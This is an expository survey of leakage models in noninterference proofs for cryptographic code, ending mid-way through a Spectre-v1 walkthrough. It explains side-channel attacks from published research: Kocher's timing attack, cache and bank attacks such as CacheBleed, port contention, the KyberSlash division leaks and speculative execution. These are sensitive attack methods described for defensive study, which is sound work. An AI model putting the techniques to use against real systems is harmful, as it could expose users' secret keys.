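# Leakage models as stated assumptions in noninterference proofs, and what AI safety specifications could take from them

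## Noninterference and the observer it assumes

A program or system satisfies noninterference when its secret inputs make no difference to what an outside observer can see of its execution. Security researchers use this property to state confidentiality as a theorem that they can prove about a program. Access control, the more familiar safeguard, only decides which programs may open a file. As Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, it does not control where the contents go once a permitted program has read them. Cryptographic code needs a stronger guarantee because it has to compute with a key without revealing anything about that key to an outsider watching it run.

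### Two runs that look the same

The definition divides a program's inputs into public and secret. Public inputs are those the outside party may know or even choose, such as a message that arrives over a network. Secret inputs are those that party must not learn, such as a key. Geoffrey Smith, in an introduction to the analysis of information flow, labels program variables L and H, for low and high security, and much of the literature does the same. Someone decides which inputs are public and which are secret. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, calls that decision the policy, and the same definition works for quite different policies. In cryptography, the programmer trusts the program with the secret. In sandboxing, where a computer runs untrusted code, the secret is everything outside the memory the code may use.

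A program is noninterferent if the outside party cannot tell apart any two runs that have the same public inputs but different secret ones.

It takes two runs because one run can hide a leak. A small example, close to one that Sabelfeld and Myers use, has a secret bit h and a public variable l that starts at 0:

```
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

When h is 0, the program never writes to l. A monitor that follows this run records no data moving from secret to public, but anyone who sees that l is still 0 can infer that h was 0, because a run with any other value of h would have changed l.

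To write this as a formula, let σ stand for a starting state of the machine and σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … for the states it passes through from there, with σ₀ = σ. Let L be a function that gives, for each state, the information that the outside party sees at that step. The whole run then produces a sequence of observations:

$$L^*(\sigma) = L(\sigma_0),\ L(\sigma_1),\ L(\sigma_2),\ \dots$$

A program is noninterferent with respect to L if, for all starting states σ and σ′ of that program,

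$$\sigma \equiv_{\text{pub}} \sigma' \;\Longrightarrow\; L^*(\sigma) = L^*(\sigma')$$

where ≡_pub means that the two states agree on all public data. The function L is the leakage model, the sequence L* is the leakage trace, and the observer is whoever sees exactly that trace and nothing else. Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte (2018), in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, use a version of this definition that attaches the leakage to the step between two states. They also require that after any number of steps either both runs have finished or neither has.

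Whether a program counts as noninterferent depends on the choice of L. If L returns nothing, every program is noninterferent, because two empty traces are always equal. If L returns the complete state, no program that holds a secret can pass, because the traces already differ at σ₀. Useful leakage models lie between these extremes. As a model reveals more, fewer programs pass, but a proof gives a stronger guarantee.

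### The original definition and its blind spot

The property and its name come from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Their version looks different at first. They describe a system as a state machine on which several users issue commands, with a function called *out* that gives what each user sees in each state. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if one can delete every command of G from the history and the members of G′ still see the same output. With w for a sequence of commands and w∖G for the same sequence without G's commands, the requirement for every w and every user u in G′ is

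$$\text{out}(w, u) = \text{out}(w \setminus G,\ u)$$

In one of their examples, a file does not exist initially, and the commands that create, write, modify or delete it do not interfere with u. The system will then always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever the others have done with it.

The deletion form and the two-run form are equivalent here. If two histories differ only in what G did, deleting G's actions from both leaves the same shortened history. Under the deletion form, u's output in each history equals its output in the shortened one, so the two outputs are equal. Conversely, a history and its shortened version differ only in what G did, so under the two-run form u's output is the same in both.

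The observer in this definition is the function *out*. Goguen and Meseguer assume that it contains all the information the system gives its users. They add, in parentheses, that users can presumably get information in other ways outside the system, "but we do not attempt to describe that". They divide the task into four stages (find out what a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, verify the model) and call only the last purely mathematical.

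Nine years earlier, Lampson (1973) had already described some of those other ways in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data on to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. The most obvious leaks on his list are writing the data to a file in the owner's directory and sending the owner a message. Less obviously, the service can encode a few bits in the bill or use file locks. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. On such a system, a service with only read permission can signal a bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can read that bit by trying to open the file for writing. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep time, the service can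 send a steady stream of bits.

The last item on the list matters most here. A service can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and another program on the same machine will detect the change in speed. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson observed that a suitable code will still carry the message reliably as long as the effect is not zero. He called channels of this kind, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", covert channels.

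His remedy was to list every channel and block each one. He did not think anyone could be sure the list was complete: "There is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". For the sake of his argument, he explicitly assumed that his own examples were a sufficient enumeration.

Lampson's service leaks on purpose, but a cryptographic library can leak unintentionally, because its running time can depend on the key and an outsider can observe it. Stephen Chong's lecture slides define such a side channel as a covert channel that a passive adversary exploits by observing it.

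### Three fragments that pass

Three one-line code examples illustrate the difficulty. In each, s is secret, r is a secret variable that receives the result, and the numbers x and n and the table T are public.

```
branch:      if s = 1 then r := (r * x) mod n
lookup:      r := T[s]
division:    r := x / s
```

We assume that s is a single bit in the branch fragment, a valid index in the lookup fragment and a positive whole number in the division fragment, so that none of the fragments crashes.

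The first observer sees only the public outputs, which here are the values of the public variables when the program ends. None of the fragments assigns to a public variable, so two runs that start with the same public values also end with the same ones. All three fragments are therefore noninterferent for this observer.

An automatic checker would give the same result. Sabelfeld and Myers survey type systems that give every variable a security label and reject a program if secret data can reach a public variable. These systems also prevent indirect flows through if statements by allowing assignments only to secret variables inside a branch that depends on a secret. The branch fragment assigns to r, which is secret, so the checker accepts it. The checker also accepts the lookup and division fragments, because they move a value that depends on s into r.

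There is no mistake in any of this. The proofs are correct for an observer who has no clock.

### Kocher's timing attacks

In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long cryptographic operations take. He attributes the variation in running time to causes including conditional statements, cache hits, and processor instructions, such as multiplication and division, that do not run in fixed time. Each of the three fragments above contains one of these causes.

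His main target has the branch fragment inside a loop. Diffie-Hellman and RSA, two widely used cryptosystems, both compute y^x mod n, where x is the secret key. A simple program goes through the bits of x one at a time, multiplying only if the bit is 1 and squaring the running result either way. The attacker knows n and how long the whole computation took for each of many known values of y. According to Kocher, an attacker may be able to collect all this by passively eavesdropping on an interactive protocol, recording the messages and timing the replies.

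The attack finds the key bit by bit. An attacker who already has the first b bits can redo the first b rounds of the loop for every y, and so knows which numbers go into the next round. The attacker guesses the next bit, calculates how long the next round should take for each y under that guess, and subtracts this from each measured total. A correct guess removes a real component of the running time, so the remaining times vary less from one y to another, while a wrong guess subtracts an unrelated quantity and makes them vary more. The attacker keeps the guess that leaves the smaller variance and goes on to the next bit with the same measurements. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because after one wrong bit no later guess correlates with the measured times.

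The timing variation that an attacker uses can be small. Kocher timed a million modular multiplications with a standard toolkit on a 120-MHz Pentium. Each took 1,167.8 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds, about one percent of the mean. From this he predicted that, early in the key, an attacker with 250 timings would prefer a right guess to a wrong one with probability 0.84. In his trials this happened 88.5% of the time. He had accurate timings of his own machine, and he warned that larger measurement errors would require more samples. He also described his attacks on the Digital Signature Standard and on the faster variants of RSA as theoretical at that point.

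Even with those limits, the result disposed of a comfortable assumption. Intuition had suggested that timing would give away something minor, such as how many bits of the key are 1, and the attack recovers the whole key. Nor does it help much to blur the clock. The number of samples the attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise, so in Kocher's example random delays with a standard deviation of one second, against an original variation of ten milliseconds, raise the requirement from a thousand measurements to ten million. He did not consider that an adequate margin. (His own preferred defence was to disguise y with a random factor before the computation, so that the attacker no longer knows what goes into the loop.)

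An observer who sees only public outputs is therefore the wrong one to assume for cryptographic code, because anyone who waits for a reply also sees when it arrives. The obvious repair is to add running time to L. The branch fragment then fails noninterference, because skipping a multiplication on Kocher's machine saves more than a thousand microseconds. Whether the lookup and the division also fail depends on the processor and can't be determined from the source code alone.

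### What the processor adds

The instruction set architecture, or ISA, specifies what each of a processor's instructions does to the registers and to memory, but not how long it takes. Programmers and compilers rely on this specification. Reineke models the ISA formally as a state machine that advances by one instruction per step.

The microarchitecture is the hardware that implements the ISA, and its model advances one clock cycle per step. Its state includes everything in the ISA's state, plus the contents of components that make the processor faster. Two processors with the same ISA compute identical results but can have very different timings. In Reineke's running example, the divider takes 32 cycles, except when the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one. The running time of the division fragment therefore reveals whether s is 1 on that processor, but reveals nothing about s on a processor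 whose divider always takes 32 cycles.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of data from main memory. Reading from the cache takes a few cycles, while reading from main memory may take hundreds. The cache moves data in fixed-size blocks and holds each block in a cache line. With 32-byte lines, the lowest five bits of an address select a byte within the line and the remaining bits determine the block. The lookup fragment leaves the block that contains T[s] in the cache. If a later read at an address the attacker controls is fast, that address is in the same block. When the table entries are four bytes long and the table starts at a block boundary, this narrows s to eight possible values.

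In speculative execution, a processor that reaches a branch predicts the outcome and carries on instead of waiting for the condition to be evaluated. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, and registers and memory look as if nothing had happened, but the cache keeps whatever the discarded instructions loaded. A secret can therefore affect timing through instructions that, at the ISA level, never ran. Reineke's example is a variant of Spectre, an attack of this type. A program checks an array index correctly, but the processor runs ahead of the check, reads secret data beyond the end of the array, and uses that data as the address of a second read.

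A leakage model can describe an observer at the level of instructions or clock cycles. Reineke defines noninterference in the same form at both levels. A guarantee about the processor connects the two definitions, and the program's author has to get that guarantee from somewhere else.

### The observer nobody names

Besides running time, an attacker may be able to observe power use. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of smart cards, which draw their power from the terminal they are inserted into. A hostile terminal can measure the current, so a program that is secure on an abstract computer that needs no electricity may be insecure on the card. They conclude that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe.

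A definition of noninterference assumes an observer, whether or not anyone writes that assumption down. Chong shows this without involving hardware, using a loop that runs forever if a secret number is positive and stops at once otherwise. The common definition compares the final public values of two runs that finish. It counts this program as noninterferent because a run that never finishes has no final values to compare. But anyone watching the machine can see whether the program has stopped. As Chong notes, the definition implicitly assumes an attacker who ignores every run that doesn't terminate.

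Every version of the definition requires some observations to be equal. If a proof does not specify which observations, the semantics of the programming language determines them. The proof therefore still assumes an observer, usually one who sees very little. In the textbook case, the observer sees only final values, not timing, cache behavior or power consumption.

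## Observers of control flow, addresses and cache lines

Around 2004, cryptographers began to define observers who see more than a program's public outputs, and three of the resulting models still shape how people write cryptographic code. In the program-counter model, the observer sees which instruction runs at each step. In the address-trace model, the observer also sees every memory address that the program reads or writes. The cache-line model is the same except that the observer sees only which cache line contains each of those addresses.

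All three are choices of the function L. Let pc(σ) be the program counter in state σ, which is the address of the instruction about to run, and let a₁, …, aₖ be the data addresses that this instruction reads or writes. On a processor with 64-byte cache lines, the models are

$$L_{\text{pc}}(\sigma) = \text{pc}(\sigma)$$
$$L_{\text{addr}}(\sigma) = (\text{pc}(\sigma),\ a_1, \dots, a_k)$$
$$L_{\text{line}}(\sigma) = (\text{pc}(\sigma),\ \lfloor a_1/64 \rfloor, \dots, \lfloor a_k/64 \rfloor)$$

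where ⌊a/64⌋ is the number of the 64-byte block that contains address a.

### The program counter

*The Program Counter Security Model* (Molnar, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2005) gave the first of these definitions. Its trace is the list of program-counter values over a whole run. The branch fragment from the previous section fails under this model because the multiplication appears in the trace only when s is 1. The lookup and the division pass because they run the same instructions whatever s is.

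Molnar and colleagues used the model to find key-dependent behaviour in real implementations of the ciphers IDEA and RC5, and in a program for the ssh protocol. They also wrote a tool that rewrites C code so that its trace no longer depends on secrets, and a checker that inspects the compiled x86 code. In their measurements, the rewritten programs took at most five times as long as the originals and used at most twice the stack space.

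The hardware assumption is that each instruction always takes a fixed amount of time, so two runs with the same trace have the same running time. In *SoK*, a survey of constant-time models, Brumley (2026) connects this assumption to the smart cards and embedded chips of the period. Many of them had no cache, so reading any memory location took the same number of cycles and a table lookup with a secret index looked harmless. Molnar and colleagues conceded that the assumption fails on some architectures, for reasons including cache effects, instructions whose timing depends on their data, and speculation.

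### The cache attacks of 2005

The first item on that list was enough to break the model on ordinary computers. In 2005, three groups showed that an attacker can use the cache to learn which part of a table a program reads, and the program-counter model permits such reads.

Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer attacked AES, a standard cipher whose fast software versions read from tables at positions that depend on the key. In one of their techniques, Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim has loaded something into that part of the cache and displaced the attacker's data. Daniel Bernstein also attacked AES, but used only statistics on coarse timings, with a remote attacker in mind.

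Colin Percival attacked RSA in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The simple RSA loop takes the key one bit at a time. OpenSSL took several bits at once and used them to select the next multiplier from a set of small powers computed in advance. Yarom, Genkin and Heninger explain in *CacheBleed* that each multiplier occupied its own set of cache lines. Percival's program ran on the same processor as the victim and shared its cache, so he could identify the multiplier in use and work back to the key.

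Kelsey and colleagues had already written that they believed cache attacks on ciphers with large tables were possible, and by 2003 other researchers had used such attacks to recover keys from DES, an older cipher. Brumley does not attribute the attacks to a design mistake in the program-counter model, since one of the model's main goals was to describe existing industry practice. The problem arose when people moved the same code to processors with caches.

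### Every address

Brumley traces the address-trace model to the advice in these three papers that neither branches nor memory addresses should depend on secrets. Programmers call code that follows this rule constant-time, although its running time may still vary with public inputs.

NaCl, a cryptographic library, adopted the advice as two policies: no branches and no array indices that depend on secret data. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2011) formalized these policies in *Formal Verification of Side Channel Countermeasures Using Self-Composition*. In their definition, a run produces two lists. One contains the label of each statement in execution order. The other contains each variable the program reads or writes, with the position if the variable is an array. A program is secure if, whenever it finishes from one starting state, it also finishes from every other starting state with the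 same public values and produces the same two lists.

The test case is a short NaCl function that checks whether two secret 16-byte arrays are equal. The obvious version compares the bytes in a loop and sets an error flag inside an if statement, which fails because the first list shows which bytes differed. The NaCl version computes the exclusive-or of each pair of bytes, which is zero if they match, and combines the 16 results into one number. It then converts that number into the answer using only arithmetic. Every call executes the same statements and reads the same positions.

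The observer in this model sees all addresses and control flow, which is a pessimistic assumption about hardware. It is based on the fact that processor designers do not build caches and branch predictors to keep this information secret, which is unlikely to change for performance reasons, according to NaCl's documentation as quoted by Almeida and colleagues. The model still depends on the assumption that nothing else affects timing. Bernstein's description of Curve25519, a cryptosystem he designed in 2006, adds a third item to avoid, other instructions whose timing depends on their inputs, and an address trace does not record those inputs.

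### Cache lines and scatter-gather

To look up T[s] when s is secret, constant-time code has to read the whole table and keep only entry s. For the large multipliers in RSA, that means a lot of extra reading. In October 2005, Intel contributed a countermeasure against Percival's attack to OpenSSL that required less work.

An ordinary table stores each multiplier in consecutive bytes. In scatter-gather, Intel's layout puts the first byte of every multiplier into one cache line, the second byte into the next, and so on. To fetch multiplier k, the program reads the byte at position k in each line in turn and puts the bytes together. The program reads from the same lines in the same order whatever k is, so only the position within each line depends on the key.

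This is secure if the time of a memory access depends only on the cache line and not on the position within it. At the time, no one had published a way to detect that position. In 2011 Ernie Brickell of Intel presented the principle as a recommendation: no secret-dependent branches, and no secret-dependent memory access "at coarser than cache line granularity". The model is limited because the recommendation does not cover secret-dependent accesses within a cache line.

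Others thought that was a serious gap. Brumley quotes Percival, who called secret-dependent access within a line "dangerous at best", and notes that Bernstein and Osvik's group had raised similar concerns. Intel's optimization manual documented one reason for concern. As Yarom and colleagues describe, some processors divide the cache into banks, each serving a particular part of every line. Reads from different banks can happen at the same time, but when two reads use the same bank, one may have to wait, so timing can depend on which part of a line is read. But no one had demonstrated an attack, and Intel continued to recommend scatter-gather and to contribute code that used it.

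### Observers as bits of an address

Doychev and Köpf (2016), in *Rigorous Analysis of Software Countermeasures against Cache Attacks*, describe all of these observers in one form. Processors divide memory into units of 2ᵇ bytes, of which cache lines are one kind, and the lowest b bits of an address give the position inside the unit. An observer who can tell units apart, but not positions inside them, sees the address with its lowest b bits removed:

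$$\pi_b(x_{n-1}, \dots, x_1, x_0) = (x_{n-1}, \dots, x_b)$$

With b = 0, this observer sees the full address. With b = 2 it sees only which four-byte cache bank is accessed, with b = 6 which 64-byte cache line, and with b = 12 which 4,096-byte memory page. Page faults can reveal page accesses. The observer's trace of a run is the sequence of shortened addresses. Applying Doychev and Köpf's full-address observer only to instruction addresses gives the program-counter model.

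For example, suppose a program reads entry i of a table, where i is a secret six-bit number. The table has 64 four-byte entries, starts at the beginning of a cache line and lies within one page. It fills four cache lines, with 16 entries in each, and entry i starts 4i bytes into the table. The observer knows where the table starts.

Suppose i is 37. The program-counter observer sees a read instruction and learns nothing about i. The cache-line observer sees an access to the third line, which holds entries 32 to 47, and so learns the top two bits of i. The full-address observer sees an offset of 148 bytes and divides by four to get all six bits. The bank observer also learns all six bits, four more than the cache-line observer, because each entry fills exactly one bank and the two address bits this observer can't see are always zero.

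A scattered layout of the same table puts the first byte of all 64 entries in the first line, the second byte in the second line, and so on. Reading entry 37 then takes four reads, one at position 37 of each line. The cache-line observer sees all four lines accessed in order, whatever the value of i, and learns nothing about i. Each four-byte bank holds bytes from four neighbouring entries, so the bank observer sees reads from the bank for entries 36 to 39 and learns the top four bits of i.

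| Observer | Address bits hidden | Bits of i learned, ordinary table | Bits of i learned, scattered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program counter | all bits of data addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Pages, 4,096 bytes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cache lines, 64 bytes | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cache banks, 4 bytes | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Full address | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Doychev and Köpf measure leakage in the same way. They fix the public inputs, count how many different traces the observer could see as the secret varies, and take the base-2 logarithm. If only one trace is possible, the leakage is zero bits and the program is noninterferent for that observer. Their tool computes an upper bound on the leakage from the compiled program, so a bound of zero proves noninterference for that observer, but a positive bound may overstate the leak.

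### Which proofs carry over

A proof against one observer often covers others. Anyone who has the bank trace of a run can produce its cache-line trace by deleting four more bits from each address. In general, a model L₁ is at least as revealing as a model L₂ if some function f turns every trace of L₁ into the corresponding trace of L₂. If two runs have the same trace under L₁, applying f to both gives

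$$L_1^*(\sigma) = L_1^*(\sigma') \;\Longrightarrow\; f(L_1^*(\sigma)) = f(L_1^*(\sigma')) \;\Longrightarrow\; L_2^*(\sigma) = L_2^*(\sigma')$$

So a program that is noninterferent under L₁ is also noninterferent under L₂. A proof against the full-address observer holds for banks, lines and pages of any size, so the programmer does not need to know which sizes the processor uses. The converse does not hold, since the scattered table is secure against the cache-line observer but not against the bank observer.

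Some observers cannot be ranked by strength. The program-counter observer sees which of two instructions a branch goes to, even when both are in the same cache line, but does not see which line a table lookup accesses. An observer who sees only the cache lines accessed, for both code and data, can detect the lookup's line yet miss the branch.

Doychev and Köpf also consider weaker observers who cannot count consecutive accesses to the same unit. If letters stand for cache lines, such an observer sees both AABCDDC and ABBBCCDDCC as ABCDC. They use this model because the slow first load of a line is easier to detect than later reads from the cache.

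Programmers had relied on roughly this observer without a proof. Version 1.5.3 of libgcrypt, another cryptographic library, always performs the RSA-style multiplication but still uses a small secret-dependent branch to decide whether to keep the result. People considered this a minor problem, partly because they expected the branch to fit into the same cache line as the code around it. Doychev and Köpf checked the compiled program, assuming 32-byte cache lines. With the compiler's usual optimization, the branch leaked nothing to this observer. Without optimization, the code was longer, and one bit leaked because part of the code fell into a line that the processor used on only one side of the branch. For a table lookup in version 1.6.1, a lower optimization level removed a leak instead. A program's security under the weaker models can therefore depend on where the compiler places the code.

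### CacheBleed

Yarom and colleagues confirmed an old concern about cache banks by building a working attack on the scatter-gather code in OpenSSL 1.0.2f. They ran it on a Sandy Bridge Intel Xeon processor, with attacker and victim on the same core. Hyperthreading lets such a core run two programs at once, and both use the same first-level cache.

The attacker reads 256 times from one bank and measures the total time. If the victim uses the same bank during that time, some of these reads have to wait and the total goes up. In a typical trace, each measurement took just under 300 cycles and the differences that mattered were a few cycles or less, so the attacker had to average over many decryptions.

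OpenSSL processed the key five bits at a time, so it needed 32 multipliers. It split each multiplier into eight-byte pieces and stored the pieces eight to a cache line, in groups of four lines. To fetch a piece, the program read from all four lines in a group and discarded what it did not need, so the lines it accessed revealed nothing about the key. But it read from the same position in each line, and that position depended on the lowest three of the five key bits.

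Yarom and colleagues recorded one trace for each of the eight positions in each of the two exponentiations that make up an RSA decryption. They averaged each trace over 1,000 decryptions, for a total of 16,000. They recovered three bits in nearly every group of five, or 60 percent of the secret exponent bits. They calculated the rest from the known relation between the two secret exponents and the public key. Their search tries both values for each unknown bit and drops a candidate when it contradicts a known bit. For a 4096-bit key, the search took three and a half minutes on 36 hyperthreaded cores.

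The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same core and the processor has bank conflicts, which the later Haswell and Skylake generations do not. Yarom and colleagues tried a related effect on Skylake. After 500,000 decryptions they could see timing differences of about a tenth of a cycle between groups of positions within a cache line, but they could not recover the key, and they estimated that collecting more samples would take months. This is some evidence that the cache-line model is closer to the truth on those processors, although timing still depends slightly on the position within a line.

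Doychev and Köpf proved that this kind of scatter-gather code leaks nothing to the cache-line observer. The attack is consistent with that proof because the attacker observed cache banks, not just cache lines. When they ran their tool with the bank observer, it reported a leak. In their test program, which had eight multipliers, this observer could distinguish the first four from the last four, a leak of one bit per memory access.

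Two papers describe the repair differently. According to Doychev and Köpf, OpenSSL 1.0.2g reads every entry in a fixed order, and they proved it secure against the full-address observer. According to Yarom and colleagues, the program always uses all 16 banks, but in an order that depends on the key. An attacker who could detect the order would still learn two bits out of five. They knew of no way to detect it, but objected to leaving a known leak in place. Doychev and Köpf analysed C code compiled for a 32-bit machine, so the two papers may be describing different parts of the library.

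### PortSmash

CacheBleed showed that data accesses within one cache line can leak. A later attack, PortSmash, did the same for instructions without using the cache. A processor core sends instructions to its arithmetic and other units through a small number of ports, and two programs on the same core compete for them. Cabrera Aldaya, Brumley and colleagues (2018), in *Port Contention for Fun and Profit*, used the resulting delays on Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake processors to learn what kinds of instructions another program was running. Brumley (2018) disclosed the attack in *CVE-2018-5407* and reported that it stole a private key from a server that used OpenSSL 1.1.0h or earlier. The attacker's program had to run on the same physical core as the victim's.

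In one experiment the victim had several branches within a single cache line, and the PortSmash attack still revealed which one it took. This removes the justification for code like libgcrypt's small branch. Brumley, a co-author of PortSmash, counts the result as a failure of Intel's model. But Brickell's recommendation did not allow secret-dependent branches of any size, so the attack is better evidence against the common practice of keeping such a branch within one cache line than against the recommendation.

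The address-trace model did not mention ports either, yet port contention is much less of a problem for code that satisfies it, because such code runs the same instructions whatever the secret is and so uses the ports in the same way. Cache banks are similar, since a fixed sequence of addresses uses a fixed sequence of banks. The more revealing model can therefore cover a hardware component that its designers never considered, as long as the component's behaviour depends only on instructions and addresses. It gives no such protection when timing depends on the values an instruction works with, or when the processor speculatively runs instructions that are not in the trace.

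A fixed instruction sequence keeps the key out of the trace, but the attacker can still learn which program is running. *PortPrint*, for example, uses port contention to identify cryptographic algorithms in code that the hardware prevents the attacker from reading.

Brumley concludes that every relaxation of the address-trace model "has eventually been exploited". The program-counter and scatter-gather cases support this conclusion. The order-dependent repair that Yarom and colleagues describe would also relax the model, but they knew of no attack on it.

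### What the weaker models save

Weaker models are attractive because they permit faster code. Doychev and Köpf measured the difference on an Intel Q9550 processor with 3072-bit keys. Fetching one multiplier took 859 cycles with scatter-gather, which protects against the cache-line observer. Reading the whole table, which protects against the full-address observer, took 3,073 cycles in libgcrypt's version and 5,579 in the repaired OpenSSL version. This step therefore took between three and a half and six and a half times as long with the stronger protection.

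However, the fetch is a small part of the work. A complete exponentiation took 61.65 million cycles with scatter-gather and 62.28 million with the repaired version, so relying on the weaker model saved only about one percent. Developers in 2005 had different processors and did not have these figures, and even a small saving per operation adds up on a busy server.

Removing a branch can slow a program far more than removing a secret address. The libgcrypt version that multiplied for every key bit took 100.7 million cycles, a third more than the 75.6 million for the version that skipped unnecessary multiplications, and it still contained a small branch.

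Sometimes a better algorithm removes the supposed slowdown. For years most people believed that AES could not be fast enough in software without table lookups at positions that depend on secret data. In 2009 Emilia Käsper and Peter Schwabe published an implementation without such lookups that set a speed record on the Intel Core 2, and NaCl adopted it.

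## Observers of operand timing, speculation and stored data

The address-trace model does not capture timing that depends on an instruction's operands, on speculative execution or on values stored in memory. Researchers have extended the leakage function L to cover each.

### Operands of slow instructions

Multiplication was an early example of operand-dependent timing. According to Brumley, the multipliers in older 32-bit ARM chips finished early if one operand began with zero bytes, so a multiplication took anywhere from two to five cycles. The address trace is the same in every case.

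The simplest extension reveals the operands in full. If u and v are the operands of the instruction about to run, then

$$L_{\text{op}}(\sigma) = \begin{cases} (L_{\text{addr}}(\sigma),\ u,\ v) & \text{if its latency varies} \\ L_{\text{addr}}(\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The division fragment, r := x / s, passes under the address-trace model but fails under this one, because the trace now includes s. Someone has to decide which instructions and operands the trace reveals. On the example processor that Reineke describes, only the divisor affects the running time, so the trace needs to reveal only the divisor. The fragment still fails because its divisor is secret, but a program that divides a secret by a public number passes.

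Some post-quantum cryptography code contained a division of that kind, and it leaked on real chips. The code implemented Kyber, a method for agreeing on a shared key that is designed to withstand quantum computers and that the US standards institute NIST has standardized as ML-KEM. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes two timing leaks in Kyber's official reference code and in several other open-source implementations.

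When a Kyber program decrypts a message, it first computes 256 numbers between 0 and 3328, one for each bit of the message. A number near 0 (or near 3328, since the numbers wrap around) stands for the bit 0, and a number near the middle of the range stands for 1. The reference code rounds each number t to a bit with this line, in which KYBER_Q is 3329:

```
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2)/KYBER_Q) & 1;
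```

The line divides 2t + 1664 by 3329 and keeps the last bit of the quotient. It contains no secret-dependent branch or address. Compilers usually turn division by a constant into a multiplication, so it was reasonable to expect no division instruction, and programmers who checked the compiled code could see a multiplication. But when Bernstein and colleagues set the compiler gcc to optimize for size, a common choice for embedded devices, it produced a division instruction.

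On a Raspberry Pi 2, gcc calls a division subroutine instead, and this takes 20 cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3329, which happens when t reaches 833. The attacker sends a specially constructed ciphertext for which one of the 256 numbers is

$$t = 208 - 72k$$

where k is one coefficient of the secret key, a whole number from −3 to 3. If k is 3, the result is −8, which wraps around to 3321 and makes the division slow. Every other k gives a number between 64 and 424 and a fast division. The remaining 255 divisions are slow in any case, so the total time shows whether k is 3. Replacing 72 with other numbers tests for other values of k, and the attacker then moves on to the next coefficient. In ten experiments out of ten, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the complete key, in two to four hours each.

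The second leak permits a faster attack. To detect manipulated ciphertexts, the program encrypts the decrypted message again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. Encryption also divides by 3329. The division is harmless when a sender encrypts a message, because the ciphertext is public, but the recomputed ciphertext has to stay secret because it depends on how a manipulated ciphertext decrypted. On a Cortex-M4, a small embedded processor, the attack took 6,144 decryptions and about four minutes when the chip counted its own cycles, and 24,576 decryptions and about 20 minutes when a second device timed the chip from outside.

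Some of the team had found the first leak while verifying a Rust version of Kyber. They translated it into F\*, a language for writing and checking proofs, using a library type for secret integers whose values cannot be divided, compared or used as array indices. The type checker rejected the first division at once. It missed the second because the team had mistakenly labelled the recomputed ciphertext public. The leakage model included division, so this time the mistake was in the policy.

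Divisions of this kind are not rare. Bernstein and colleagues extended the memory-checking tool Valgrind to report secret operands, and ran it on the key-agreement methods in a large benchmark collection. It flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations, though they did not check how many an attacker could exploit. The problem has since recurred. Brumley lists a 2026 vulnerability, CVE-2026-22705, in RustCrypto's implementation of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme.

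### Revealing part of an operand

A division rarely reveals its operands completely, so L_op is often too strict. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing fine-grained constant-time policies*, developed a method for checking and compiling programs that takes the leakage model as a parameter. Instead of a whole operand, the model can reveal some function of it. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, give an example in which a division reveals only the sizes of its operands. Writing |u| for the number of bits in u, without leading zeros, the model for a division instruction is

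$$L_{\text{size}}(\sigma) = (L_{\text{addr}}(\sigma),\ |u|,\ |v|)$$

If the secret s is 37 in the division fragment, the observer learns that it has six bits and so lies between 32 and 63. The fragment therefore still fails if s can be any positive number. If s is always between 32,768 and 65,535, however, it always has 16 bits. Two runs with the same x then have the same trace, so the fragment passes, although it would still fail under L_op.

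Whether that proof means anything depends on the divider. Bernstein and colleagues measured one on a common Cortex-M4 chip and found that dividing n by d takes between 2 and 12 cycles. Apart from the special case of zero, the time changes only when

$$\frac{n}{2^{|d|-1}}$$

reaches 1, 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on in steps of four powers. Whether n has reached one of these thresholds depends only on |n| and |d|, so on this chip the size model covers all the variation they found.

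A leakage model in which division reveals only the sizes of its operands would fail on the Raspberry Pi 2. There the division subroutine takes 20 cycles longer for 3329 than for 3328, although both numbers have 12 bits. Someone who treated the subroutine as a single operation under this model could prove a leaking program secure.

The more precise models also make proofs harder. A checker for the address-trace model only has to track which values depend on secrets, but one for the size model has to reason about the values themselves, for instance to establish that s always has 16 bits. The cache-line model also requires reasoning about values, because a proof has to show that the secret part of an address never changes the line. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried their method on code from OpenSSL and wolfSSL, another cryptographic library. They found a bug in OpenSSL and supplied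 a formally verified fix.

### A bounds check that leaks

All the models so far leave out the instructions that a processor runs speculatively. Reineke's Spectre example, a bounds check followed by two reads, belongs to the variant called Spectre-v1, which exploits branch prediction:

```
if input < size(A) then
    y := A[input]
    z := B[y]
```

The input, the table sizes and the contents of A and B are public, but the data beyond the end of A is secret. Suppose A has 16 entries, numbered from 0, and the attacker wants to know the value at position 20.

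1. The attacker runs the program several times with valid inputs, so that the branch predictor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends the input 20. The processor does not yet have the result of the comparison, predicts that the check will succeed and continues with the next line.
3. It reads A[20], which is outside the table, and puts the secret into y.
4. It reads B[y], and the cache keeps the line that contains this entry.
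5. The comparison turns out to be false. The processor discards y and z and jumps to the end of the program, but the line stays in the cache.
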